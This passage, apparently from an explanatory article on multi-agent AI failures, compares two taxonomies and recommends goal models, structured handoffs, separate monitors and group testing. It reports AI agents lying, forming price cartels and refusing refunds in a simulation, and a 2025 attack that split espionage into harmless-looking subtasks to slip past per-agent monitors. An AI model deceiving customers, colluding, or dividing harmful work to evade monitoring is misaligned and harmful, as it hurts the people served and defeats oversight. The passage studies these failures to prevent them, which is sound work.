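Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and warns that preventing one can encourage another. Training agents to cooperate may make them abandon their own tasks for a group's goal, while training them to resist exploitation may make them aggressive. He gives the example of Claude models that lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect the models from hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out.

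A report for the Australian government instead classifies systems by who can control them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe three tiers:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls all the agents.
- Federated governance: several organisations follow shared rules.
- Open environments: no central authority exists.

They also separate the conditions that make a failure more likely from the failure itself. Some controls prevent failures, others limit the damage, and "assurance activities" check that the controls work.

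The table applies both reviews to the cases above. Anderson discusses the migration experiment as a conflict, but the other entries are interpretations.

| Case | Anderson | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing game | Collusion | Misaligned incentives, if the sellers belong to different organisations |
| Job queue | Miscoordination, made worse by agents failing in the same way | Agents that share one model and its blind spots |
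| Sepsis team | A group that lacks the safety of its members | No agent checks the result against the overall task |
| Migration example | Conflict | Depends on whether one organisation controls all three agents |

Reid and colleagues' approach is more useful for deciding who should act. For systems under one organisation, though, they concentrate on failures between cooperating agents and errors that spread from one agent to another. Neither category covers three employees of one company giving their agents contradictory instructions. A goal model would help here, and the company would have the authority to settle the conflict.

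They also warn that a goal model can leave out actors. A company may think it controls every agent in its system when a customer is using their own agent, and a model of only the company's agents would not show this.

One control that Reid and colleagues emphasise is structured handoffs, in which agents pass information in a fixed form instead of free text. In their example, a chatbot tells a booking agent that an employee needs a flight to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the missing details and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, it would see that the departure airport and cabin class were blank and ask for them. A goal model can help design the form, because each dependency identifies something one agent needs from another.

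Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another developer, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way. Monitors that follow each one separately can still miss a harmful plan divided among several agents. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents. A goal model with the attackers' main goal at the top would show the purpose of each subtask, but only the attackers could have supplied that goal.

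### What to model and what to test

Better models could prevent some of these failures, mostly by including a missing actor or assigning a goal that had no owner. Answering other questions requires observing the agents together.

| Failure | What the model should include | What tests should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers collude | Customers, and the possibility that sellers act together | How far prices stay above cost, with and without a private channel |
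| Agents flood a queue | The owner, the queue's capacity and the number of agents | How many requests agents send when many run at once |
| A team's program misses sepsis cases | One agent responsible for the complete program | Whether that agent tests the program and fixes it |
| A group ignores a decisive fact | Who holds which information | Whether agents share the fact and the others use it |

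The goal model can guide the tests by identifying whose interests to measure. A tester who recorded only the sellers' profits would have counted the price agreements as a success. With customers in the model, she can see that she needs to record prices as well.

Agents need to be tested in groups as well as alone. Anderson finds that very few of the evaluations developers publish with their models test agents in groups. A single group test may not be enough, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis and the smallest on news.
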